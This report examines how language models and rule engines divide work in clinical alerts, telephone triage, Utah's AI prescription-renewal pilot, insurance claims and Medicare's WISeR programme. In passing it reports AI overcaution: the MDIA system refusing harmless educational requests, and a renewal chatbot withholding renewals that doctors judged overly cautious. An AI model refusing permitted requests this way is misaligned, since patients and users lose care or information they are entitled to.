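Clinicians routinely make judgments that are unusual for a benefits office, such as deciding from a doctor's note whether someone is "medically frail." Clinical decision support is software that helps them, for example by warning a doctor about a dose or suggesting how urgently a caller needs care. Its rules come from clinical guidelines. Unlike an official bound by the tax code, a doctor should depart from a guideline that doesn't suit the patient.

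The facts are also less certain than a wage on a payslip. Patients forget which tablets they take, and a headache may be harmless or an early sign of something serious. Some decisions also have no safe default. A payments team can hold a doubtful invoice for a day with little harm, but withholding a painkiller leaves someone in pain, and sending every caller to an emergency department makes the sickest people wait longer.

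Usually, a language model reads the notes or talks with the patient, and encoded rules check doses, drug interactions, emergency signs and contraindications, which are conditions that make a treatment unsafe. *MDIA* (2026), an experimental system of several model-based agents, checks a small table of dangerous combinations, such as pregnancy with an ACE inhibitor (a common type of blood pressure drug), before it writes a medical text. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) applies its rules after the model and looks up the disease terms in the model's text.

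A rule can only respond to what the model has recorded. If a note says "baby due in March" and the model doesn't record a pregnancy, the rule about ACE inhibitors in pregnancy won't apply. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that models had particular trouble with contraindications and interactions when a consultation only implied the risk.

### From a note to an alert

Suppose a doctor writes "Paracetamol 1 g qds, plus two co-codamol at night when pain bad". "Qds" means four times a day, and co-codamol is a combined painkiller with 500 mg of paracetamol in each tablet. In this example, the hospital has encoded a daily paracetamol limit of 4,000 mg, or 3,000 mg for adults under 50 kg.

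The model returns one row for each medicine, with the dose, the frequency and a quotation from the note. It marks the co-codamol "as needed" and reports that the note gives no weight. A product table supplies the paracetamol content of co-codamol, so the model doesn't have to know it. The engine then calculates:

```
paracetamol tablets = 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 mg every day
co-codamol tablets  = 2 × 500   = 1,000 mg on some nights
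daily total         = 4,000 mg, or 5,000 mg with co-codamol
limit               = 4,000 mg, or 3,000 mg if weight is under 50 kg
weight              = unknown
```

On days with co-codamol, the total exceeds both limits, so the engine can issue an alert without knowing the weight. On other days the answer depends on the weight, and the engine should ask for it. The doctor might see:

> The patient may take up to 5,000 mg of paracetamol on days when they use co-codamol, which is above the 4,000 mg limit. The note reads "two co-codamol at night when pain bad". The patient's weight is not on record. If it is under 50 kg, the regular dose alone is too high.

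*Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tests whether language models make mistakes on questions like this about over-the-counter medicines, including giving a definite answer without enough information. A rule engine avoids that mistake as long as one of its rules refers to the missing fact.

This division of work can't prevent reading errors. If the model reads "qds" (four times a day) as "qd" (once a day), the total falls to 2,000 mg and the engine issues no alert. The doctor and patient then have nothing to question, whereas a family whose benefit the engine wrongly refuses at least receives a letter it can dispute.

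### Telephone triage

Handschuh and colleagues compared systems for telephone triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The combined system did worse than the model alone until they corrected a single fault in the model that judged callers' replies. After that, the two were about equally accurate. The combined system passes unclear answers to a person and sends only the judgements about emergency signs to a stronger model.

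The comparison is good evidence that a combined system makes faults easier to find. The system stores the reason for each verdict, so a developer can read through them and notice a verdict that contradicts its reason. When a model handles the whole call and recommends the wrong level of care, it is much harder to tell which of its many judgements was wrong. The repaired system had already been run with the 14 simulated callers in the main test, so its score with new callers, 199 of 200, is the fairer result.

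Simulated callers also answer from a script, whereas a real caller may be frightened, play down chest pain or be ringing on behalf of a confused parent. They have no later health outcomes, so researchers cannot learn whether the advice did harm. Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *TriageSim* that regulation restricts access to real conversations between nurses and patients, so researchers often have little choice but to use simulations. The team generated about 800 artificial conversations from structured health records, and software that classified the urgency agreed only modestly with the correct levels.

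Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested a combined system on many more cases, using written notes instead of conversations. GPT-5.2 reads the note, chooses one of 314 telephone guidelines and answers every question in that guideline with yes or no. Each guideline groups its questions by level of care, from calling an ambulance to staying at home. A fixed rule then picks the most urgent level with a "yes". The table shows results for 566 invented cases, which nurses had checked.

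| | Right level of care | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Model reads the guideline and decides | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Model answers the questions, rule decides | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the guideline. Without it, the model had to guess what one publisher's guidelines recommend, so its 47% score is not a fair measure of its medical judgement. The rule added another five percentage points, but it reduced the more dangerous error, sending someone to care that is not urgent enough, by only about one point. A newer model might close that gap without the rule. On a subset of 50 cases, the combined system was right 98% of the time, and five expert nurses were right 94.4% of the time.

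These cases suited the system unusually well, because the guidelines' publisher wrote each one to test a particular question in a particular guideline. On two outside sets, with 43 and 37 cases, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts found that the case descriptions in these sets lacked the detail needed to decide without questioning the patient. The system can't ask questions, and it treats anything the note doesn't mention as a "no".

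For example, one question asks whether the patient is vomiting red blood or black material, with an exception for a few red streaks on a single occasion. If a note mentions blood but not how often, the exception doesn't apply and the case stays urgent. If the note mentions vomiting but not its colour, the answer is "no" and the system moves on to less urgent questions. Treating missing details as "no" is therefore cautious for exceptions but can miss urgent symptoms. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can record "unknown" and ask the caller.

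### Treatment guidelines and medication rules

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar division on treatment guidelines. A small language model extracts the patient's findings, encoded rules select the treatment path, and the model writes the plan. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft the rules, which the researchers reviewed and froze before the tests.

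On one benchmark, the combined system with the model Qwen3-8B reached the guideline's conclusion in 96.3% of cases, compared with 83.7% for the best method in which the model itself followed the guideline. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the combined system was almost exactly as accurate as its closest competitor, a team of model-based agents (69.7% against 69.4%), but it needed 2 model calls per case instead of about 21.

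Lung cancer was harder. Its stage depends on the tumour, the lymph nodes and whether the cancer has spread. The model extracted these findings and the rules calculated the stage, but the full staging was exactly right in at most 32% of cases. This was still better than every other method tested. Most of the errors presumably came from the model misreading the records, since the rules did the calculation. When the researchers supplied the correct stage, 70.6% of the drugs in the English plans were right, compared with 65.2% when the system had to find the stage itself. These figures measure agreement with reference plans, so they don't show how many of the wrong drugs would have harmed a patient. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model would probably read the records better.

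Another approach is to train a model on medication rules, so it needs no rule engine when it answers. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) reports that such a model scored 86.4% on a rule-based safety measure, while a baseline that applied rules from the drug database DrugBank scored 82.4%. This supports the view that a model can learn more than a fixed set of rules covers. About 20 of the trained model's 500 test answers still contained moderate to severe safety violations. A rule engine might have caught some of these, and a hospital could run one alongside the model.

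### Too many alerts

Doctors who see many irrelevant alerts start dismissing them unread, a problem known as alert fatigue. The paracetamol alert could be correct and still irrelevant if the patient takes co-codamol twice a month and has already discussed it with the doctor. Strict rules produce many alerts of this kind, which can make the important alerts less effective.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous. The figures below are invented, including the share of alerts that doctors read.

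| | Strict rules | Selective rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prescriptions flagged (of 10) | 9 | 7 |
| Harmless prescriptions flagged (of 990) | 99 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that doctors read | 30% | 90% |
| Dangerous prescriptions that doctors notice, on average | 2.7 | 6.3 |

The strict rules flag more dangerous prescriptions, but the selective ones prevent more harm. Testing the engine alone would make the strict rules look better, so a hospital also has to measure how its doctors respond to the alerts.

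A language model could reduce the number of alerts by detecting a line such as "stopped co-codamol last week". But if the model misread such a line, it could suppress a correct alert about a real overdose. A hospital could limit this risk by always showing the most serious alerts and letting the model move the others down the list, with the line it relied on shown for each.

Adding a model doesn't necessarily make software less cautious, either. Without a guideline, GPT-5.2 chose care that was too urgent in 44% of the triage cases. The system in *MDIA* refused too many harmless educational requests because they mentioned drug names. The paper also summarises *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), in which a model detected clinical issues with 100% sensitivity but fully resolved only 46.9% of cases. The model's main failure was applying guidelines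 without regard to the patient's circumstances.

### When is decision support a medical device?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The law exempts decision support that meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. This guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and is not legally binding. Exempt software must:

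- not process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings
- display or analyse medical information, such as notes, single test results or guidelines
- support or give recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgement
- let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software

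The paracetamol alert probably qualifies for the exemption. It uses a note and a weight, it is shown to a doctor, and the FDA lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies among its examples of recommendations. An engine that blocked the prescription would be harder to exempt, because the FDA does not exempt software that gives a specific directive.

The FDA generally expects software to offer several options, but a rule engine often returns only one. The agency says it won't enforce the device rules for a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency left open how to determine when only one option is clinically appropriate.

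Triage software is much less likely to be exempt. The FDA believes a professional facing a critical, urgent decision won't have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so even a perfect trace wouldn't help. Software that gives recommendations to patients also counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some products.

Whether a doctor can independently review the output of a model and an engine depends on what the software shows. The FDA recommends that the software explain in plain language its method, the data behind it and how well it performed in studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected values for each patient. An engine can easily show the limit, the calculation and that the patient's weight is missing. If the alert also quotes the text the model read, "1 g qds", the doctor can check the model's reading in seconds. Such an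 alert is easier to review than a recommendation from a model alone, because the model's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

If the model overlooks a line in the note, the doctor can find it only by reading the whole note, and when no alert appears, the doctor has no recommendation to review. The criterion also concerns the software's intended use, so a product could meet it even if busy doctors accepted every recommendation without checking. Meeting the four criteria therefore doesn't prove that a product is safe, and some health systems separately require a safety case for such software.

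### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether software can renew prescriptions without a clinician. Since January 2026, a chatbot from Doctronic has handled 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can temporarily waive its laws for such trials.

The software may renew only 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, or 192, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled or addictive substances, or changing a treatment plan. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how a renewal works. The software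 verifies the patient's identity and location, then asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It checks for warning signs, interactions and contraindications, and passes any problem to a clinician. If it finds none, it sends the prescription to the pharmacy, and the patient pays $4.

A fixed drug list protects patients no matter what they type. The other checks depend on what patients tell the chatbot, so a patient who forgets to mention a second medicine may pass the interaction check.

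In the pilot's first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal, so the software does not make the final decision. Doctors will check 10% of cases in the second phase and random samples in the third. Fierce Healthcare reported after seven months that the pilot was still in its first phase, and on 12 October 2026 Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, still described reduced oversight as a plan.

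In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 of every 100 cases. Doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate, leaving about 2 of the 72 that neither supported. The software did not approve the other 28, and doctors called 31% of these decisions, or about 9, "overly cautious". In each of these 9 cases, a patient could have run out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a doctor.

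Doctronic's own doctors supplied these figures, and the state has started an independent review. The bigger weakness is that the doctors judged each renewal by the information the software had gathered. If the software missed a new kidney problem, the doctors probably did too, and they would have agreed with a dangerous renewal. Access to the patient's health record would provide a separate source of information. In May, the state's AI office considered requiring this access in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

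Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would help patients whose renewals were held up needlessly, but someone would also have to count the additional wrong renewals. That will be harder in the second phase because if 20 of 1,000 renewals were wrong, a 10% sample would contain only about two of them.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state's AI office refused to suspend the pilot, partly because doctors were reviewing the renewals. That reason will be much weaker once the second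 phase begins. The office and the licensing board have since formed a joint working group.

Utah's waiver doesn't cover federal law, and the FDA's guidance treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. But the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term, so the pilot will end in January 2027 unless the state extends it. Yesil reports that other companies in Utah's programme are moving into refills for chronic diseases and first prescriptions for acne. Unlike a refill, a first prescription is for a drug that no clinician has already decided suits the patient.

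## How is the work divided in insurance claims?

A patient's insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment that a doctor has prescribed. American health insurers decide whether to pay for some treatments in advance, through prior authorization, and for others when the clinic sends a claim. According to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a review by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers process millions of claims a year with some form of automation. Insurers have for some time used decision trees, a simple kind of rule engine, to generate approvals.

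### An injection for back pain

Suppose a warehouse worker has a steroid injection for back pain. The clinic bills her insurer $600 for the injection and $150 for the X-ray guidance. Her policy, invented for this example, pays 80% of the price of medically necessary treatment. It counts an injection as necessary if she has had pain for at least three months and six weeks of physiotherapy have not brought "adequate relief".

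| Step | Question | Answer in this claim | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Was she insured on that day? | Yes | Rule engine |
| Coverage | Does the policy exclude the treatment? | No | Rule engine, if the exclusion is precise |
| Coding edits | Do the billing codes fit together? | The injection's code already includes the guidance, so the $150 drops out | Rule engine |
| Medical necessity | Did she need the injection? | Depends on her notes | Judgement |
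| Price | What does the insurer owe? | 80% of $600, or $480 | Rule engine |

A claimant's doctor writes, "Physio since February, some help, still can't stand through a shift". A language model can extract the start date, and a rule can count the weeks. Deciding whether "some help" counts as adequate relief takes judgement. If the model also drafts a recommendation, it might write "Physiotherapy brought relief, criteria not met", and the insurer would pay nothing instead of $480. A reviewer has little reason to disagree with that draft unless they open the note and see that the claimant still can't stand through a shift. An insurer could also use a model to sort claims into those the software pays immediately and those that go to a reviewer.

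The number of insurers that use language models for this is unclear. KFF cites a survey in which 84% of 93 insurance companies reported using AI or machine learning, but those terms include older tools that predict a decision from past claims. KFF's clearest example of generative AI is clinic software that summarizes visits and adds the summaries to patients' records. An insurer's model may therefore read a note that another model wrote. Checking a quotation against that note would confirm that the note contains "some help", but not that the patient said so.

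In Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, medical necessity is even less precise than in the invented policy. The statute excludes whatever is not "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosis or treatment, and Ziegler (2026) explains in *AI-Generated Denials* that neither Congress nor the health department has issued a binding definition. Some critics find the resulting decisions inconsistent, while others reply that no definition could keep up with medicine or fit every patient. Medicare also has national and local coverage determinations, which require or rule out payment for particular services, and a rule engine could apply the precise ones. Private insurers have increasingly relied on such rules over the past two decades. Ziegler cites the legal scholars Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz, who warn that this reliance may leave patients with unusual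 conditions without effective recourse.

### Software may approve, but a person must refuse

Lawmakers have mostly let insurers automate approvals but required a qualified person to make or review refusals on medical grounds. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers run Medicare plans, a health professional must review such a refusal, and the insurer may not rely on software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. In Medicaid plans run by private companies, "an individual" with suitable expertise must make any decision to deny a service.

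Many states have added their own laws, which differ in what they require of the reviewer. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) and *AI health insurance laws* (RISE, 2026) summarise those passed this year. Some of these laws also cover downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper version of the service than the clinic billed.

| State and start date | What must happen before an insurer refuses or reduces payment |
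|---|---|
| Washington, June 2026 | A licensed physician or other health professional makes the decision on medical necessity |
| Indiana, July 2026 | A health professional reviews the medical record before the insurer downcodes a claim on the basis of AI alone |
| Iowa, July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides, and the written refusal names the criteria |
| Georgia, January 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves the refusal |
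| Utah, January 2027 | A health professional uses independent medical judgement, which the AI's recommendation must not dictate |
| Illinois, January 2028 | A person reviews every downcoding decision |

A requirement like Indiana's would help the warehouse worker most, because it would direct the reviewer to the note that the model misjudged. But Indiana's law covers downcoding, not refusals of this kind. A regulator can check whether a reviewer opened a file more easily than whether their judgement was independent, so Georgia's standard is easier to enforce than Utah's, though Utah's sounds more demanding.

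The state laws also leave large gaps. According to KFF, almost all of them concern medical necessity and don't necessarily cover administrative refusals, such as a finding that the policy excludes the treatment. Suppose the worker's policy excludes injuries at work, and the model misreads "can't stand through a shift" as meaning that her job caused the pain. The engine would then apply the exclusion and refuse the claim. Because that refusal is administrative, the law may not cover it, and possibly no clinician would see the claim.

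The other large gap is self-funded employer plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself. Most American workers with insurance through their job belong to one, and federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules. The federal law requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but no guidance explains what that means when software does the reviewing. In one case, which didn't necessarily involve AI, the Department of Labor accused a claims administrator of automatically refusing claims in bulk without assessing each patient's medical need. The administrator agreed to a settlement that set up a fund for the patients.

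### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. Its regular contractors check only a small percentage of claims before payment, and the government pays them for the cost of the reviews (congress.wiki, 2026). In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began piloting the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in six states. Under the pilot, private technology companies review requests for 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections in the spine.

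CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) tells the companies to use "enhanced technology" together with clinicians, but does not specify what kind of software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for records of the programme, reports that the public knows little about the companies' systems. WISeR is therefore evidence about AI-assisted refusals in general, not necessarily about language models.

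A doctor who wants to give a spinal injection can request approval first. The company checks that the request concerns one of the 13 services, comes from the right state and names a valid patient. It then compares the documents with Medicare's coverage, coding and payment rules. It should normally answer within three days, or two if the case is urgent. If the doctor treats the patient first instead, the regular contractor suspends the claim until the company has reviewed the medical records.

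| Outcome | When it happens | What a clinician must do | What the doctor can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional affirmation | The request meets the criteria | No separate confirmation | Treat the patient within 120 days |
| Non-affirmation | The request fails the criteria, contains technical errors or lacks documents | Confirm that it doesn't meet the criteria | Resubmit, ask to speak to a specialist, or treat the patient anyway and appeal when Medicare refuses the claim |
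| Dismissal | For example, the patient's Medicare number is invalid | Nothing, since nobody reviews medical necessity | Usually send a new request |
| Refusal for missing records | The clinic doesn't send the records within 45 days | Nothing, since there are no records to review | Appeal |

A non-affirmation comes before any claim exists, so it is not formally a refusal to pay. To get a decision that anyone can appeal, the doctor has to give the injection knowing that Medicare will refuse the claim. If the doctor won't take that risk, the patient can only hope that a resubmission succeeds.

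CMS's descriptions of the clinician's role also differ slightly. On its website, quoted in The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), the agency says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. Under the guide, the company first concludes that a request fails, and a clinician must then review the request and "confirm" this before the letter goes out. A clinician who starts from a proposed refusal may reach a different result than one who starts from the patient's file, even if both read the same documents.

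### How the companies earn money

The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a treatment, up to 20% according to EFF. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that the agency starts from the average regional cost of a service and applies several adjustments, including one for the company's accuracy and speed. According to EFF, poor quality scores reduce the payment by only 5% to 10%.

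If an injection costs Medicare $1,000, a company might receive $200 for refusing it, or $180 if the company's quality score is poor. It receives nothing for an approval. CMS replies that several safeguards remove the incentive to refuse too often. A company gets no payment if a resubmission or appeal overturns its refusal, and it gets at most one payment per patient for each service. It also bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payments or end a company's participation.

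These safeguards work best when doctors persist. Suppose a company wrongly refuses a request, and a second review would cost it $40 (an invented figure). If the doctor resubmits, the company approves the request and loses $40, but if the doctor gives up, the company earns $180. On these figures, wrong refusals are profitable whenever more than about 18% of doctors give up, unless an audit finds them. The calculation leaves out the risk of losing the contract, so it shows only how strongly the company's profit depends on the percentage of doctors who give up.

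### What the released records show

About 1,000 pages that EFF published in September 2026 show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the programme's first three months. Virtix, one of the two, refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. The refusals alone don't prove that Virtix was too strict, because the programme targets services that CMS suspects doctors overuse, and a request can also fail because of missing documents.

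In October, EFF released more than 800 further pages. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) presents them as a reason for stronger legal limits. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes the letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March.

| Company and state | What CMS criticised | Company's reply |
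|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases had no decision letter, some after 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed a late start and technical faults, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of refusals that "raise questions" | None in the release |
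| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still not working a month after the original deadline | None in the release |

Most of these failures concern letters and portals, not the quality of the software's judgement. They still affect whether patients can challenge a decision, because a patient can't respond to a blank letter. Hanson notes that the agency's letters show it setting deadlines and threatening to withhold payments, but don't establish that patients lost necessary care.

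Other evidence shows that the reviews delay care. In a Washington survey of 16 hospitals, also reported by Hanson, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously completed in about two. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection. On one trip he learned that he needed approval first and had to come back. In Word & Brown's reprint of the article, an insurance supervisor at an Oklahoma clinic complains that reviewers ask for images already in the file. That is a reading error, though it is unclear whether software or a person made it.

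The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. CMS maintains that it has not changed what Medicare covers. Both statements can be true, because whoever decides what is "reasonable and necessary" for a patient has considerable power even if the wording of the standard stays the same. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, but some lawmakers want to stop its funding.

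### Does the reviewer's signature change the result?

Schwarcz told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen requires a human to sign off on AI's proposals but doesn't specify what the sign-off involves. EFF questions whether WISeR's reviewers have the time and authority to overrule the software.

The best available figures come from Texas, where 62% of WISeR requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, according to Healthcare Dive. This would mean that people reversed more than half of the initial refusals, but CMS requires a clinician to review every refusal before the company issues it, so the 62% should already include human review. The later approvals may have come from doctors resubmitting with better documents, not from the required review. The comparable approval rate in Medicare Advantage was 92%, but that covers a much wider range of services.

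More detailed figures would help. In June, members of Congress asked CMS for each state's numbers of approvals, refusals, dismissals and appeals (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Two of the companies referred reporters to CMS when asked about their data (Think Global Health, *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*). Even the state figures wouldn't show how often a clinician disagreed with the software before a letter went out. An insurer could measure this by giving its reviewers some files with a deliberately wrong draft refusal and counting how many they correct.

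Staffing probably matters as much as the legal wording. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests a day and its software approves 700. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, the other 300 need 100 hours of clinicians' time. Eight clinicians working eight hours each can review only 192, so the backlog grows by 108 a day. They could keep up by spending less than 13 minutes on each file, which is easy to choose when the law requires a signature but sets no standard for the review.

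Some lawsuits against insurers allege that no person examined the patient's case at all. Ziegler describes a complaint alleging that UnitedHealth used AI in place of medical professionals. According to the complaint, Carol Clemens entered a nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse. She could not walk unaided, eat solid food or say more than a few words at a time. Her doctor had prescribed a stay until at least 18 January 2024, but UnitedHealth stopped paying after ten days and rejected her appeal within a day. She went home, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed. Humana and Cigna face similar suits.

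These are allegations, and the courts have not yet decided the cases. They also concern algorithms that insurers were using by 2023, so they are poor evidence of how well today's language models read medical notes. They are more relevant to who checks the result, because an insurer can skip the review with any kind of software.

### When approving is the mistake

Automatic approval can also do harm. An unnecessary spinal injection puts the patient at risk, and other people pay for the injection through taxes or premiums. CMS created WISeR partly for this reason, and cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is wasted.

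About a month before its launch in Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. EFF's records show that the company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, because CMS would not delay the launch. This was much better for patients than refusing every request, but it removed the programme's intended protection against unsafe or wasteful treatment. It also didn't guarantee prompt treatment. In March, Ohio providers complained of long waits, including more than six weeks for the tracking number that accompanies a decision.

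Automatic approval is easier to justify for small property or motor claims, where a mistake loses money but doesn't harm anyone's health. Suppose a motor insurer pays windscreen claims of up to $300 once a model has read the invoice and a rule engine has checked the policy. Having an employee review a claim would cost $40. If 5% of claims are false and the average false claim is for $200, paying every claim without review loses an average of $10 per claim. Automatic payment stays cheaper than reviewing every claim until 20% of claims are false.

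That percentage may not stay at 5%, because people will learn that an invoice for $290 gets through. The insurer can watch for this by sending a random sample of small claims to an employee. Applying the stricter of two verdicts would stop more false invoices but also delay honest customers.

State laws that reserve refusals for clinicians apply to health insurance, so when software refuses a claim, a driver has less protection than a patient. Insurance regulators in at least 25 states have issued guidance based on a model bulletin that covers all types of state-regulated insurance and activities such as claims handling and fraud detection. According to KFF, the guidance requires AI-supported decisions to comply with existing insurance law and tells insurers to adopt controls. Under this guidance, regulators can ask a motor insurer how it tested its software and what results the software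 produced, for both payments and refusals.

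## Where should the handoff sit?

Many American insurance laws put the handoff between two outcomes: software may approve, but a qualified person must refuse. Within such limits, an agency or insurer still has to choose which parts of a case software may settle. It can choose one step at a time, because reading a payslip, judging whether a son is "temporarily absent", calculating a benefit and writing a letter go wrong in different ways. Four questions help to place each step:

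1. Do explicit rules fix the right answer? If they do, the rule engine should produce it, once someone has checked the code against the law.
2. If they don't, can anything independent of the model confirm its output? A payroll record can confirm a wage, whereas a second run of the same model often repeats the first run's mistake.
3. What does each kind of error cost, and can anyone undo it?
4. Can the person concerned see the facts and dispute them before the decision takes effect?

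The first two questions usually settle all but a few steps, and answering the third requires numbers. A "yes" to the fourth lowers the error rate, because applicants often know their own circumstances best.

### A threshold for letting software decide

Let p be the measured chance of a material error if software decides, and q the chance if a person does. H is the cost of having a person handle the case, and E is the cost of a wrong decision. Software then costs p × E per case on average, and a person costs H + q × E. Software is cheaper if:

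```
p × E < H + q × E
p     < q + H / E
```

Suppose H, the cost of having a caseworker decide a case, is 30, and caseworkers get 1% of cases wrong. A wrong refusal costs 2,000, roughly ten months of payments at 192 a month, and a wrong grant costs 500. Software may then refuse only if fewer than 2.5% of its refusals are wrong (0.01 + 30/2,000), but it may grant if fewer than 7% of its grants are wrong (0.01 + 30/500).

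An agency therefore has to measure the two directions separately. In this invented example, software has processed 10,000 files:

| | Software's grants | Software's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong | 90 (1%) | 60 (6%) |
| Threshold | 7% | 2.5% |
| Cost if software decides | 45,000 | 120,000 |
| Cost if a person decides | 315,000 | 50,000 |

The overall error rate is 1.5%, which is below both thresholds, so an agency that looked only at that rate would automate every decision, at a cost of 165,000. Sending only the refusals to caseworkers would reduce the cost to 95,000.

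The general argument for giving software more authority to grant than to refuse depends on wrong refusals doing more harm than wrong approvals. The reverse can be true, as when software renews a drug that has become dangerous for the patient. In such cases, a person should check the approvals.

A person can also check part of a case instead of handling all of it. Checking one doubtful line of a payslip might cost 2 instead of 30, which lowers the threshold for refusals to 1.1%. The less a check costs, the more often it is worth asking a person. An engine can help keep these checks small, because in the design by Handschuh and colleagues it can work out which missing evidence would settle an open point.

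The agency also needs enough cases to know that p is below the threshold. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends about 3/t clean audits, where t is the acceptable error rate, to support any claim that nobody needs to review a task. If the true error rate were t, a random sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. By this rule, the agency needs 120 clean audits for refusals and 43 for grants. However, software that gets only 1% of refusals wrong would have a 70% chance of making at least one error in 120 cases, so a good system needs a larger sample with a few permitted errors.

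### What the formula leaves out

The formula lets a saving elsewhere offset any loss. But if the law gives people a right to human review, an agency can't withdraw that right just because review costs more than the losses it prevents.

An average also doesn't show who bears the errors. A missed payment of 192 is an annoyance to a family with savings but a serious loss to one without. Error rates can also differ between groups. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested a method that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. On 15 datasets with one common and one rare class, the overall guarantee could hold even when the set contained the right answer for under 1% of rare-class cases. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the rare class's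 figure by 61.7 percentage points on average. A benefits agency could set a separate threshold for families with an absent child, provided it has enough such files.

People may reduce some of this unevenness. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found smaller differences by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status when staff worked with an algorithm than were estimated for the algorithm alone.

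Whether errors recur is also missing. If software misreads "semi-monthly", it can repeat the mistake every month in a hundred files, though an agency that finds the mistake can correct all hundred together.

Finally, the formula leaves out the value of being heard. A parent may tell a caseworker something that no form covers, and the error rates reflect this only if it changes the result. Even when it doesn't, many people would consider it part of a fair decision that the parent could put the family's case to someone with the power to act on it.

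### Asking the model how sure it is

The thresholds above apply to whole groups of cases. Sending only the doubtful refusals to a caseworker would be more efficient, and the obvious way to find them is to ask the model how confident it is in each decision. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that decisions it gives 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Language models are often overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap was largest on hard questions. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they reported 34.2% confidence, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. On easy questions they were often underconfident. A single confidence cut-off would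 therefore send too many easy cases to people and too few hard ones.

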